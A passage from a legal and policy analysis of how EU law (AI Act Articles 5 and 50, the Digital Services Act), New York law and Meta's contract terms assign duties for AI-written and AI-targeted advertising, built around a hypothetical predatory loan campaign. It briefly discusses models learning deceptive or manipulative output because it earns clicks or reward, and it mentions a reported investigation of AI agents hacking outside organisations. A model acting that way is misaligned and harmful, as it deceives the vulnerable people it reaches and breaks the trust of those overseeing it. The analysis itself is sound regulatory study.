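For elections, the Act again relies on exposure. Annex III covers systems for influencing how people vote, but leaves out those "to the output of which natural persons are not directly exposed", such as tools for organising a campaign. The Commission places software that targets and delivers political advertisements in the Annex III category, but not software that drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver. This matches its treatment of interaction, where a person who reviews the output and passes it on breaks the direct link, even though voters read the slogan and never see the targeting decision. Under the draft,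 components that jointly serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a single product that both wrote and delivered political advertisements would probably be high-risk as a whole.

For loans, Annex III covers systems that assess whether someone is creditworthy. The Commission says that a system for making personalised marketing offers is not high-risk, so long as its classification of customers plays no part in that assessment. The loan campaign is therefore not high-risk. It is hard to see why the high-risk rules should cover how people find out about jobs but not how they find out about loans, especially as the Commission treats access to credit as an essential service. One possible reason is that people can usually apply for a loan whenever they like, whereas a vacancy closes. But being able to look for a loan on their own would not protect people from the loan campaign, in which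 the software finds people in debt and shows them a false promise.

### What labels do to advertisements

A label is meant to help the person who sees it, but it also affects the advertiser's income. Researchers at New York University and Emory University tested banners on the Google Display Network, which places advertisements on websites and in apps. They compared advertisements made by human experts with versions modified by AI and with others made entirely by AI. According to the abstract of *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Compass Lexecon, 2025), the advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks, the modified ones showed no significant gain, and disclosing AI's involvement led to a loss of up to 31.5%.

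The 31.5% needs a baseline. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, it is a comparison with unlabelled advertisements made by humans. Dataïads, which sells advertising software, gives the underlying click rates as 3.73% for the human advertisements and 4.44% for the AI ones, from a test with about 106,000 impressions. Together these figures imply the following:

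| Advertisement | Clicks per 100,000 impressions |
|---|---|
| Made by AI, no label | 4,440 |
| Made by human experts | 3,730 |
| Made by AI, with a label | about 2,560 |

An advertiser with a finished AI image would therefore lose about 42% of its clicks by labelling it, considerably more than the headline 31.5%. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* repeats the headline figure without naming a baseline. If the comparison was with unlabelled AI advertisements, the last row would be about 3,040, but the order of the rows would be the same. The advertiser would still have an incentive to use AI if it can avoid the label and to hire a photographer otherwise.

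An advertiser can lawfully avoid the Article 50 label in several ways, such as photographing the product and generating only the background, or using a cartoon. If these choices replace invented customers and flattering product pictures, the rule does some good even though few people see a label. But by the same figures, an advertiser also gains by leaving off a required label if nobody notices.

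Advertisers have reason to hide AI's involvement even without a labelling law. *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026) compared 4,633 "sibling" advertisements that the same advertisers ran under identical conditions, some with AI-made images and some with human-made ones. The AI images got more clicks, but only when they did not look AI-made.

A study with 900 Americans suggests otherwise. The research company MediaScience tested four ways of labelling video advertisements, and none reduced the main measures of advertising performance, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*. The company ran the study with MediaPet, its own AI video platform, so it had an interest in finding labels harmless. The results may still be compatible, since watching a video in a study is different from deciding whether to click on a banner. Some viewers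 may also have missed the label, in which case it did not hurt the advertisement's performance because it did not inform them.

None of these experiments tested whether labels help people make better decisions. The Decoder reports that people rated even identical images lower once they knew that AI had made them. That reaction is sensible if the picture is meant to show what a product looks like, but in the loan campaign it would work against the truthful variants. Suppose the label cuts clicks on the 30 labelled variants by 31.5% and the delivery loop otherwise runs as in the earlier example. After four adjustments, the false variants would have 65% of the impressions, slightly more than the 62% they would have without labels.

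### The case for the narrow reading, and against it

The best reason to limit disclosure to interaction and deepfakes is that people stop noticing labels they see everywhere. The Commission warns of "banner blindness" when discussing chatbot notices. Meta and Google use AI to help choose almost every advertisement they show, so a label disclosing this would appear on nearly all of them and would not help people tell them apart.

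The advertising industry also argues that labelling should be proportionate to risk. In August 2026 the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, issued the second version of its voluntary disclosure framework. Its central test, as Rijo (2026) describes it in *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study*, is whether the use of AI creates a material risk of misleading consumers. If it does, the advertisement needs a label. A shop that generates furniture pictures without photographing any furniture must disclose this, while a supplement company that puts a real product photograph in a generated gym need not. The IAB argues, in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *IAB*, that labels where there is no such risk penalise advertisers "without protecting consumers".

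The IAB is largely right on this point, although it represents the companies that would lose the clicks. But its framework has the same gap as Article 50. The IAB counts AI use as material if it could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is factual. The lender's false sentence fits that description well, yet the framework generally requires no label for advertising text.

The argument against the narrow reading starts from the purpose of Article 50, which the Commission says is to reduce deception and "manipulation at scale". A delivery system reaches far more people than most chatbots. The borrower also cannot ask it why it selected her, whereas she could at least question a chatbot she suspected. These points do not show that she needs a label. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, doubts that disclosure alone can deal with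 the larger threats to European democracies, and disclosure seems no better suited to dealing with a false promise about debt.

A more persuasive objection is that, outside a few listed uses, the Act requires little of marketing systems beyond marks and labels, although it bans certain manipulative systems. Job advertising shows that lawmakers can instead require a provider to examine whom its delivery software reaches and leaves out, without putting any notice on the advertisement. Doing the same for credit would burden many ordinary lenders and the firms that sell them software, and it would not by itself remove a false sentence from a batch of 200. But it would make someone responsible for studying how the software affects people in debt. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act if they meet the Act's conditions on risk.

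## Manipulation and lawful persuasion under the EU AI Act

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act concern influence over people's decisions. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people into decisions that cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A system can fall under either ban even if it does not converse with people and is not on the Act's high-risk list. Both bans can apply to software that writes a loan advertisement and to software that picks its audience, so they extend further into back-end marketing systems than any other part of the Act.

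These bans carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. In July 2026 the EU added bans on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that points (a) and (b) were left unchanged.

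The European Commission explains how it interprets the Act's bans in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). It published the text in February 2025 and formally adopted it in July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Like the guidelines on Article 50, these are not binding. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because the fines are the highest in the Act and violations interfere most with other people's freedoms, although the second reason sounds more like an argument for reading them broadly.

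### The conditions

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Someone puts the AI system on the market or into service, or uses it | The same |
| Means | The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide as they otherwise would not | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
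| Harm | The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The same |

A system breaks the ban only if it meets all four conditions and there is a plausible causal link from the technique or exploitation, through the person's behaviour, to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts this link as a fifth condition.

Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, often by exploiting a cognitive bias. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, such as the lender's promise about debt collection.

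Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. It also doesn't require that the system impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, because, in the Commission's view, the person's vulnerability has already reduced that ability. A truthful advertisement can therefore violate Article 5(1)(b).

The bans were narrower in the Commission's original proposal, which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, covered only subliminal techniques intended to change behaviour. The European Parliament's amendments extended the bans to manipulation, deception and unintended effects. They also added social and economic situations to point (b), which would otherwise have little to do with loans.

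### Manipulation that nobody intended

The word "purposefully" in the Act suggests that somebody must have intended to manipulate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a critique of how EU law handles false and misleading output from generative AI, reads the Act this way and concludes that the Act misses most of the problem.

The Commission considers a technique purposefully manipulative if it objectively aims to undermine free choice, whether or not any person had that aim. A system may learn to manipulate because its training data contains a lot of manipulation or because manipulative output earns more reward. It may also learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. For example, a model might learn to promise an end to debt collection because people click on such promises.

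A court could still side with the critics. The Act doesn't require the distortion of behaviour to be intended, but the word "purposefully" describes the technique. The dispute may not matter much for false claims, since the Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category to which "purposefully" doesn't apply.

The Commission also says that a generative system that incidentally produces false statements may not count as deceptive. This applies particularly if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive matters, such as health or elections, where serious harm is likely.

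It is hard to tell whether a model produced a false text by accident or because training made it more deceptive. In the clearest result from the experiment with simulated shoppers, training raised the number of false texts from about five in 200 to about seven. Nobody could detect so small an increase from a single batch, so an authority would need the vendor's own test results from before and after training.

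### Whose decision, and how much harm

To judge whether a system distorts behaviour, an authority considers how it would affect an average member of the group it targets. The Commission borrows this test from EU consumer law, where the average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that this consumer may still have cognitive biases. An authority has to show only that the system is capable of changing the average person's decision, not that some percentage of people changed their minds.

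If a message is so personalised that considering the average reader is of little use, the authority can examine the message's effect on a specific individual instead. The loan campaign is a difficult case because the tool writes for everyone, while the delivery system chooses each reader individually.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission judges significance by factors including how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. A bruise is normally too minor to count, but an irreversible loss typically qualifies.

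### Where persuasion ends

Nearly all advertising tries to change what people do, so the Act has to allow some persuasion. Its recitals, introductory passages that help courts interpret the law, provide that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not "in themselves" harmful manipulation.

According to the Commission, persuaders are open about what they are doing, provide accurate information and leave people able to evaluate it. Manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent can affect whether a technique is allowed. A language course, for example, may use subliminal techniques if the learner knows about them and freely agrees. A practice is also more likely to be lawful persuasion if it complies with other laws, such as the data protection rules on personalised advertising.

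Two of the Commission's examples are close to marketing. The Commission treats personalised recommendations as persuasion when the system bases them on people's preferences, works transparently and gives people controls. It considers a system manipulative if it secretly infers consumers' emotions and then offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy.

Ordinary advertising delivery uses people's past behaviour, as the recommender does, but like the second system it also looks for the moment when someone is most likely to act, and few people see how. If the second system is manipulative because it reads emotions, the ban would not cover software that found the same moment from taps and scrolling, even though the shopper would pay the same inflated price. It makes more sense to focus on the hidden timing and the worse deal, since the ban is meant to prevent harm.

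Even the emotion-reading system doesn't necessarily break Article 5. If it manipulates someone into paying €10 too much for headphones, it hasn't caused the significant harm that the ban requires. Article 5 also doesn't ban every advertisement that falls short of the Commission's ideal of persuasion, which includes explaining the AI system's objectives and how it works, something hardly any advertisement does.

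An advertisement can also mislead even if every word is true, as *Beyond Accuracy* stresses. Suppose a lender advertises "One loan, one monthly payment" to a borrower who owes €10,000 at 12% interest, which she would pay off over three years at €332 a month. The lender offers her 9% over seven years, at €161 a month. The slogan is true, and both the rate and the payment are lower, but she will pay about €3,500 in interest instead of about €1,960. Citing consumer case law, the Commission accepts that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. Whether an extra €1,560 is significant harm probably depends on the household.

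### Exploiting people in debt

A "specific social or economic situation" means belonging to a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty. The Commission mainly has long-term situations in mind, but says temporary ones, such as over-indebtedness, may count. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the loan campaign. A predictive algorithm targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people who live in low-income postcodes and are in severe financial difficulty. It exploits "their susceptibility to such advertisements because of possible despair" and causes them significant financial harm. The example involves no conversation or false statement, so choosing the audience can be enough to break the ban.

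The Commission also describes targeting that falls outside (b). A company may use broad characteristics such as a person's phone brand and model, the size of their city, or how much and where they travel. These may roughly reflect income, but they don't identify the person as a member of a vulnerable group.

That is reasonable for each characteristic on its own, but delivery software combines many signals. An old phone, no recent travel and repeated taps on debt advertisements may together identify people in financial trouble better than a postcode does. The Commission treats postcodes as a possible proxy for a vulnerable group because they can correlate closely with it. By the same logic, an authority should test how well the software's final prediction identifies people in debt, instead of examining the inputs one at a time.

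Targeting ads for debt consolidation at people in debt isn't exploitation in itself. The product is meant for them, and a cheaper loan may help them. The Commission excludes lending systems from the ban on exploitation if they lawfully take a client's economic situation into account to protect and support vulnerable people.

### The loan campaign as written

In the original campaign, the lender targets adults in general and each variant gets an equal share of impressions. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't apply, because nothing in the campaign exploits anyone's situation. Whether Article 5(1)(a) applies is harder to determine.

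*Conduct.* The vendor put the tool on the market, and the lender used it. This condition is easy to meet.

*Technique.* Four of the 200 variants contain a false claim, and nobody intended them to. If the vendor warned its customers about errors and tried to filter them out, it has a good argument that these were accidents. That argument is weaker because the warning reached the lender's employee but not the borrower who saw the claim. An authority could also argue that debt is a sensitive subject, since the Commission's list of sensitive contexts gives only examples.

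The finding on distortion may depend on whether the authority defines the targeted group as all adults or as the people likely to want the loan. The false promise to stop debt collectors gives the average adult little reason to apply, because no collectors are pursuing her, but it could be decisive for someone whom collectors phone every day.

*Harm and causal link.* Applying for a loan costs little. The serious harm comes later, if the borrower believes collection has stopped, ignores a letter from the court and loses a case she could have defended or settled. The link is plausible, but few people who see the advertisement are in a position to suffer this harm.

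The original campaign probably doesn't break Article 5, because the false claims look accidental and serious harm seems unlikely. If an authority were in doubt, the Commission's narrow reading would favour the lender.

### The same campaign aimed at people in arrears

Now suppose the delivery system concentrates on people who have fallen behind on their debts. For illustration, people in arrears make up 5% of the original audience and 60% of the new one. Suppose also that one in every thousand showings of a false variant to someone in arrears leads to a serious loss. For a campaign of 100,000 impressions, the results are:

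| Delivery | Impressions of false variants | Shown to people in arrears | Expected serious losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | 2,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Mostly people in arrears | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| Mostly people in arrears, with the false variants at 62% after four adjustments | 62,000 | 37,200 | 37 |

The Act doesn't specify what probability makes harm "reasonably likely", but 37 expected losses would be hard to dismiss. The advertisements have the same text in all three rows, so an authority that examined only the writing tool would miss most of the danger.

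The accident defence also becomes weaker. The model may have written the false sentence by chance, but the delivery system gave it 62% of the impressions because people clicked. The vendor could still say that its tool didn't choose the audience, and the platform could say that its software didn't write the claim. The Commission interprets "use" to include using a system as part of a larger one, which gives an authority some basis for looking at the two systems together.

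Article 5(1)(b) now fits better than (a). The Commission recommends applying (b) when the exploitation targets a vulnerable group, and people in arrears may qualify as over-indebted. If the lender requested this audience, an authority would have a strong case.

The case is harder if the software found the audience by itself. The Commission says that a system with an inadvertent bias does not automatically exploit the people it affects. It takes a stricter view if the system relies on a close proxy for their situation, or if a company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them, knows that significant harm is likely, and doesn't correct the problem. The lender sees only totals and may not know who is getting its advertisements, while the platform can find out more easily.

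Removing the four false variants would probably make the campaign lawful under Article 5, provided the loan is fair. If the loan were ruinously expensive, the campaign could violate Article 5(1)(b) even with 200 truthful variants.

### Small harms to many people

The requirement of significant harm has attracted the most criticism. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper on testing models, separates harm caused by the process of manipulation from harm caused by its outcome. According to the paper, manipulation always wrongs people by undermining their ability to think a decision through, even if they lose nothing. The Act largely omits this harm and covers harmful outcomes. The paper adds that small harms to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

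If one marketing system manipulates 5 million people into wasting €2 each and another costs 100 families €5,000 each, the first does 20 times as much damage, but Article 5 is much more likely to cover the second. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also says that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. That appears to rule out the €2 losses, however many there are.

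*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) objected to the original proposal on the grounds that harm can also build up in one person's life without any single event being serious. The Commission has partly answered this objection by counting cumulative effects and saying that short-lived harm may be significant if it happens often.

The usual reply about the €2 losses is that consumer law already covers lesser harms, and it is a good one. EU law on unfair commercial practices has no threshold of significant harm, and it applies to the lender's false sentence whether or not anyone ends up in court. A ban with fines of up to 7% of turnover is a poor tool for small overcharges, and without its significant-harm threshold it could cover much ordinary advertising.

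The reply is less convincing for the companies that supply the lender's software. Consumer law mainly concerns businesses that deal with consumers, but Article 5 also lets an authority act against whoever put a harmful system on the market, potentially before an advertiser has used it.

### Proving the link

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) predicts that significant harm will be difficult to prove when a chatbot manipulates someone. Harm from advertising is even harder to prove because, while a chatbot user may have a transcript, the borrower probably can't show which variant of the ad she saw.

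The legal standard makes an authority's task a little easier, because it requires a plausible link rather than a controlled experiment and lets the authority act before the harm occurs. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors only where the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee them. The lender might argue that the borrower's existing debts caused her losses, but a company that advertises debt-consolidation loans can foresee that some of its readers are in debt.

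However, an authority needs the platform's records to show that a delivery system concentrated false claims on people in arrears. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, has had sole responsibility since 2 August 2026 for enforcing the Act against providers of AI systems built into very large platforms. Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and retain relevant data, but such an order can't recover records the company has already deleted.

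These powers weaken the objection that only the platform holds the data, but they also divide the case between the AI Office, which supervises the platform, and a national authority, which supervises the lender. If the national authority suspects the platform, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

### Enforcement so far

Searches of public reports up to December 2026 found no authority that had enforced Article 5 against advertising or marketing software, though there may be unannounced investigations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations as the first test of the Act's enforcement.

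Part of the explanation may be that national enforcement started slowly. EU countries had to name their authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Consumer law also gives authorities an easier option. To act against the lender under Article 5, they would have to prove significant harm and a causal link, while under consumer law they could start from the false sentence.

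## Who answers for an advertisement that software wrote or changed

Before an authority can act over the loan campaign, it has to decide which company to act against. The AI Act gives duties to companies as providers or deployers of a particular AI system, not of an advertisement. The loan campaign uses one system to write the variants and another to deliver them, so a company can have duties for the delivery system and none for the writing system.

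### Roles in the loan campaign

The vendor's role is the easiest to assign because it sells the writing tool under its own name, which makes it the provider even if it paid another firm to build the tool. The Act also covers a vendor outside the EU if people use the tool's output inside the EU, although the European Commission makes an exception for incidental or unforeseeable use of systems that nobody has put on the EU market.

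A developer that only sells the vendor access to its general-purpose model is neither the provider nor the deployer of the tool. Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to models, but the Commission encourages developers to build marking into them so that companies like the vendor can comply more easily. Other parts of the Act impose duties on model developers, but those duties don't make a developer answerable for a particular loan advertisement. When Meta or Google builds an advertising tool on its own model, it is also the provider of the tool.

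A company can also become a provider by changing a system it bought. The Commission's example is a firm that modifies someone else's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts the result into service under its own name. If the lender retrained its tool on its own click results and gave it to its branches as "LoanWriter", it would become the provider and would have to mark the output. Uploading a logo and a list of banned phrases would probably not make it a provider.

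In the original campaign, the lender is a deployer. According to the Commission, a company uses a system under its authority if it takes responsibility for deciding to use it and for how it is used, including the output. The company doesn't need technical control of the system. The lender's employee chose the tool, told it what to advertise and published the results. If she read only 20 of the 200 variants, the lender is still the deployer for the other 180. She isn't a deployer, because she works under the lender's instructions.

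The answer can change if the lender hires an advertising agency. A company is still a deployer if contractors operate the AI system on its behalf and under its control. It is not a deployer if it only commissions an advertisement and does not decide or control whether and how the agency uses AI. A lender that orders "200 variants from this tool" is therefore probably a deployer, but if it orders "a campaign for our loans", the agency is the deployer instead.

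This distinction gives the lender a reason not to ask how its agency works. The damage is limited because the labelling duty passes to the agency, which knows what software it used. The lender is also still subject to consumer law if the outsourced campaign makes a false claim about its loans.

A platform that only distributes AI-made content from others is not a deployer of the system that made it. But the platform is both provider and deployer of its own delivery software, because it built that software, put it into service under its own name and uses it to fill advertising space. The lender may also be a deployer of the delivery software, since it sets the objective, budget and audience. The lender's status hardly matters for labels, because delivery probably doesn't require one. But if the software concentrated the false variants on people in arrears, that status could matter under Article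 5, which also bans using a system in a prohibited way.

### When the platform changes the advertisement itself

Suppose the lender stops using the writing tool and uploads a single advertisement, with a photograph of a real customer and a headline that its lawyer has approved. An update to the lender's account has switched on the platform's generative feature, which replaces the customer with a photorealistic image of a woman who does not exist and adds the line "Apply today and the calls stop". Nobody at the lender sees the new version before it runs.

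The platform is clearly the provider of this feature. But if the picture counts as a deepfake, the deployer has to label it, and the Act doesn't specify who the deployer is when a platform acts without being asked.

There is a good case that the platform is the deployer. It switched the feature on and decided which advertisements the feature would alter and what changes it could make. The lender could hardly have decided any of this, because it had never heard of the feature. The Commission exempts platforms whose role "is limited to disseminating or transmitting" content that others created, but this platform created part of the advertisement. If a company can commission an agency without becoming a deployer, a lender that only buys advertising space should have an even stronger case for not being one.

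The platform would reply that a company can have authority over a system without having technical control of it. The lender chose an automated product to advertise its own loans, under terms that may have warned it about AI changes, and it could have turned the feature off. On this view, the platform resembles a contractor operating a system on the lender's behalf. Default settings are also common in software. The maker of a word processor that corrects spelling by default doesn't become the deployer of the spelling checker in every customer's office.

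The spelling comparison is weak because the writer can see the correction before she sends the letter. The contractor comparison is weak too, because contractors normally act on instructions and the lender gave none. Rijo reports that Exverus, the agency that found unrequested changes in its clients' campaigns, said that Meta "auto-applies the enhancements" and that many of the options are hard to find. Advertisers have little control over a setting they don't know about.

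The better reading is that the platform is the deployer until the advertiser has asked for the change or had a fair chance to see and refuse it. An advertiser that finds out and leaves the feature on becomes a deployer too, because it has made a decision. The definition does not limit a system to one deployer. Bookshop.org found an AI-generated drawing in its advertisement and turned off all of Meta's AI advertising features. Under this reading, it would not have been a deployer when the drawing appeared, but it might have become one if it had kept the feature. No authority or court appears to have ruled on the question.

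A more recent case is harder to classify. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Bram Van der Hallen, a digital marketing adviser, found that Meta's software could take discounts from a shop's website and show them in a copied advertisement, even if the shop had turned promotions off in the original. A separate setting in Commerce Manager, Meta's tool for managing product catalogues, allowed this. Meta could argue that the shop permitted the change through that setting, and the shop could argue that it had refused the change on the advertisement itself. The shop's argument seems stronger, because someone who copies an advertisement would reasonably expect to copy its settings. A discount is also a factual claim about price, and customers may be misled if the offer has expired or applies only to new customers.

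If the lender were the deployer in the example, it would have to label a picture it had never seen. The platform may add a label anyway. Meta says it puts an "AI info" label on advertising images that its generative tools created or significantly edited. But in the Commission's view, labelling content doesn't make a company a deployer, so a platform could add labels while denying that it was required to.

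Deciding who the deployer is would do little about the false line, which probably needs no visible label regardless of who added it. The platform also could not escape Article 5 by showing that it was only the provider, because the article's bans cover providers too.

### Meta's revised terms

In autumn 2026 Meta tried to make advertisers responsible by contract for its AI's changes to their ads, but the new terms have not taken effect. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on reporting by the trade magazine Adweek, describes a new "AI Features" section in the company's revised Commercial Terms. Advertisers would have been "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI features created or changed, including features that Meta switched on itself. The section also warned that the features might make mistakes and placed "any and all risks" on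 the advertiser. A business would have accepted the terms by continuing to use Meta's products commercially after receiving notice.

Advertisers already bore much of the responsibility. Under earlier wording that Adweek quoted, they could "choose to use the Ad Creative AIs", and they, not Meta, were responsible for how they used the output. Under the new section, their responsibility would no longer have depended on that choice. Meta told Adweek that it was folding its existing generative AI terms into its main advertising terms. That may be accurate, but if Adweek's reading is right, the terms also changed in substance.

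The exact wording is uncertain. Rijo could not open Meta's preview of the terms to check Adweek's quotations. The earlier passage does not appear in the Commercial Terms of March 2024, which do not mention AI. It probably comes from Meta's Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, one of four documents that Meta planned to update.

The revised terms were due to take effect on 30 October. On 23 October Meta postponed them to 20 November, saying it needed time to explain "what's changing and what's not", according to *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20* (Rijo, 2026). On 5 November Meta took down the preview and paused the changes indefinitely, according to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026). *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that the pause was still in place on 10 November.

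A backlash from customers who feared legal risks probably explains only a small part of the reversal, although The Express Tribune's *Meta pauses planned terms updates, keeps existing rules in place* (2026) gives it as the reason. Most of the public opposition that Tameez describes came from news publishers and politicians, who objected to a different clause that would have let Meta collect content from businesses' websites. Media organisations in Norway and Brazil also won preliminary injunctions against the terms. Meta could therefore settle its dispute with publishers and bring back the AI Features section unchanged.

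### What a contract can and cannot settle

Meta's existing terms for advertisers, as Rijo describes them, limit its liability to $100 or the fees the advertiser paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Advertisers also agree to cover Meta's costs if others bring claims against it.

Suppose the lender spent $40,000 on Meta's advertising in the past year, and the line about the calls costs it $300,000 in compensation and legal fees. Even if the lender proved that Meta was at fault, the cap would let it recover only $40,000, and it would have to pay the other $260,000 itself. If borrowers sued Meta instead, Meta could try to make the lender cover its costs. Courts don't enforce every such clause, but a small lender might not be able to afford to challenge one.

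The contract doesn't bind the borrower, who never signed it, or a public authority. If the AI Act makes Meta the deployer of a feature, Meta can't transfer that role to the lender by contract. It can only try to recover a fine from the lender, where the law allows that.

An advertiser that accepted Meta's revised terms would be accepting the blame for the decision to deploy the system, not making that decision. Meta might still use the contract as evidence, because the Commission explains authority as "assuming responsibility" for the decision to deploy, and the advertiser would have explicitly assumed responsibility. But the Commission also says that the deployer decides for what purposes and how to use the system. If accepting the blame were enough, any platform could contract out of a deployer's duties by adding a paragraph to its terms.

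Leaving some of the cost with the platform also makes practical sense, because the platform can do more to prevent the mistakes. Three Meta engineers described an internal AI agent that worked in demonstrations but "started hallucinating" in production. Rijo reports that Meta replaced it with fixed rules that pass work to 14 specialised agents, and that only one of the seven steps now uses a language model's reasoning. An advertiser can't redesign Meta's creative tools this way. It can switch them off, if it finds the setting, or check the advertisements after they start running.

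Regulators can also examine the contract itself under public law. On 30 October the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, began investigating whether Meta has abused a dominant position by imposing unfair terms on businesses. *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (CMA, 2026) covers both the existing terms and the revisions, so the pause doesn't end the case. The CMA plans to gather initial information until January 2027 and has made no finding. However, its announcement emphasised a concern about Meta's use of website content (CMA, 2026), and it may never rule on who should pay for AI changes to advertisements.

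### How New York and the advertising industry assign the duty

New York's synthetic performer law, in force since 9 June 2026, requires whoever produces or creates an advertisement to disclose that it contains a synthetic performer, but only if they actually know that it does. A synthetic performer is an AI-made figure that looks like a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

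The knowledge condition protects an advertiser that didn't know what a platform had done to its ads, but it can also benefit one that doesn't check them. Suppose 30 of the lender's 200 variants show invented customers who count as synthetic performers. An employee who reads 20 variants at random will see about three of the 30, and the lender could argue that it didn't know about the other 27. A court might reject that argument if the lender knew that its tool routinely invented people. The EU definition of a deployer has no knowledge condition, so the lender can't avoid being a deployer by checking fewer variants.

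The New York law also leaves unclear whether anyone must disclose the invented woman when a platform inserts her. The lender doesn't know she is there. The platform's software created her, but the platform may not "actually know" what its software put into one advertisement among millions. If neither company has actual knowledge, neither has to disclose her.

Industry rules don't fill this gap. Microsoft's advertising policies, like those of most platforms, make advertisers responsible for complying with the law. The test in the IAB's voluntary framework is whether the use of AI could materially mislead consumers. This works for a finished advertisement, whoever switched the software on, but an advertiser can't apply it to a change it doesn't know about. Requiring platforms to show advertisers every altered version before it runs would help more than another rule about who is to blame.

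### What each party sees, changes and answers for

If authorities treated a platform as the deployer of the tool it uses to alter advertisements, the platform would both see most of the pipeline and answer for much of it. That would weaken the premise that no single party does both. In the table, "answers for" refers mainly to responsibility under the AI Act, and it covers consumer law only for the lender's own claims.

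| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests and replies, if it keeps them | The model and its safeguards | Its duties for the model, but not individual advertisements |
| Marketing software company | Instructions, settings and every variant | The tool's prompts, checks and defaults | Marking the output, and Article 5 as provider |
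| Agency that decides to use AI | The variants and campaign totals | Wording, pictures and settings | Any visible labels, and Article 5 as deployer |
| Lender that uses the tool itself | The variants and campaign totals | Wording, budget, audience and whether to publish | Any visible labels, Article 5 as deployer, and its claims under consumer law |
| Lender that merely commissions an agency | What the agency shows it | The brief, the budget and its approval | Its claims under consumer law |
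| Platform that only delivers | The finished advertisement, impressions and clicks | Who sees it, and whether it runs at all | Its delivery software, but not labels on other companies' content |
| Platform whose tool alters the advertisement | The versions before and after, impressions and clicks | The alteration, the default setting and delivery | Marking the output, Article 5, and visible labels if it is the deployer |

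## What the Digital Services Act makes visible about advertisements

A platform usually sees more of an advertising campaign than the advertiser does. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), an EU regulation on online services that has applied in full since 17 February 2024, requires platforms to share part of what they see. Its advertising rules apply to the platform that shows the advertisement, so an authority doesn't have to work out who is the provider or deployer of an AI system. The rules apply whether a person or a model wrote the text.

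The Act requires platforms to give some information to the person who sees an advertisement. *Very large platforms* and search engines must also publish a searchable archive of their advertisements, called an *advertising repository*. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines as very large once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can fine these companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

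### What the borrower can find out

Article 26, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform to let the viewer identify in real time that she is looking at an advertisement, on whose behalf the platform shows it, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main parameters that determined who would see it. If she can change those parameters, the platform must also explain how. In the loan campaign, the borrower would see a mark such as "Sponsored" and the lender's name, but she might have to open a menu to see the parameters.

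The menu might list the lender's intended audience as adults in Germany, which would be accurate but would also describe tens of millions of people who never saw the advertisement. It would leave out the reason the borrower in the earlier auction example saw the loan while her neighbour saw shoes, which is that only the borrower had tapped advertisements about debt.

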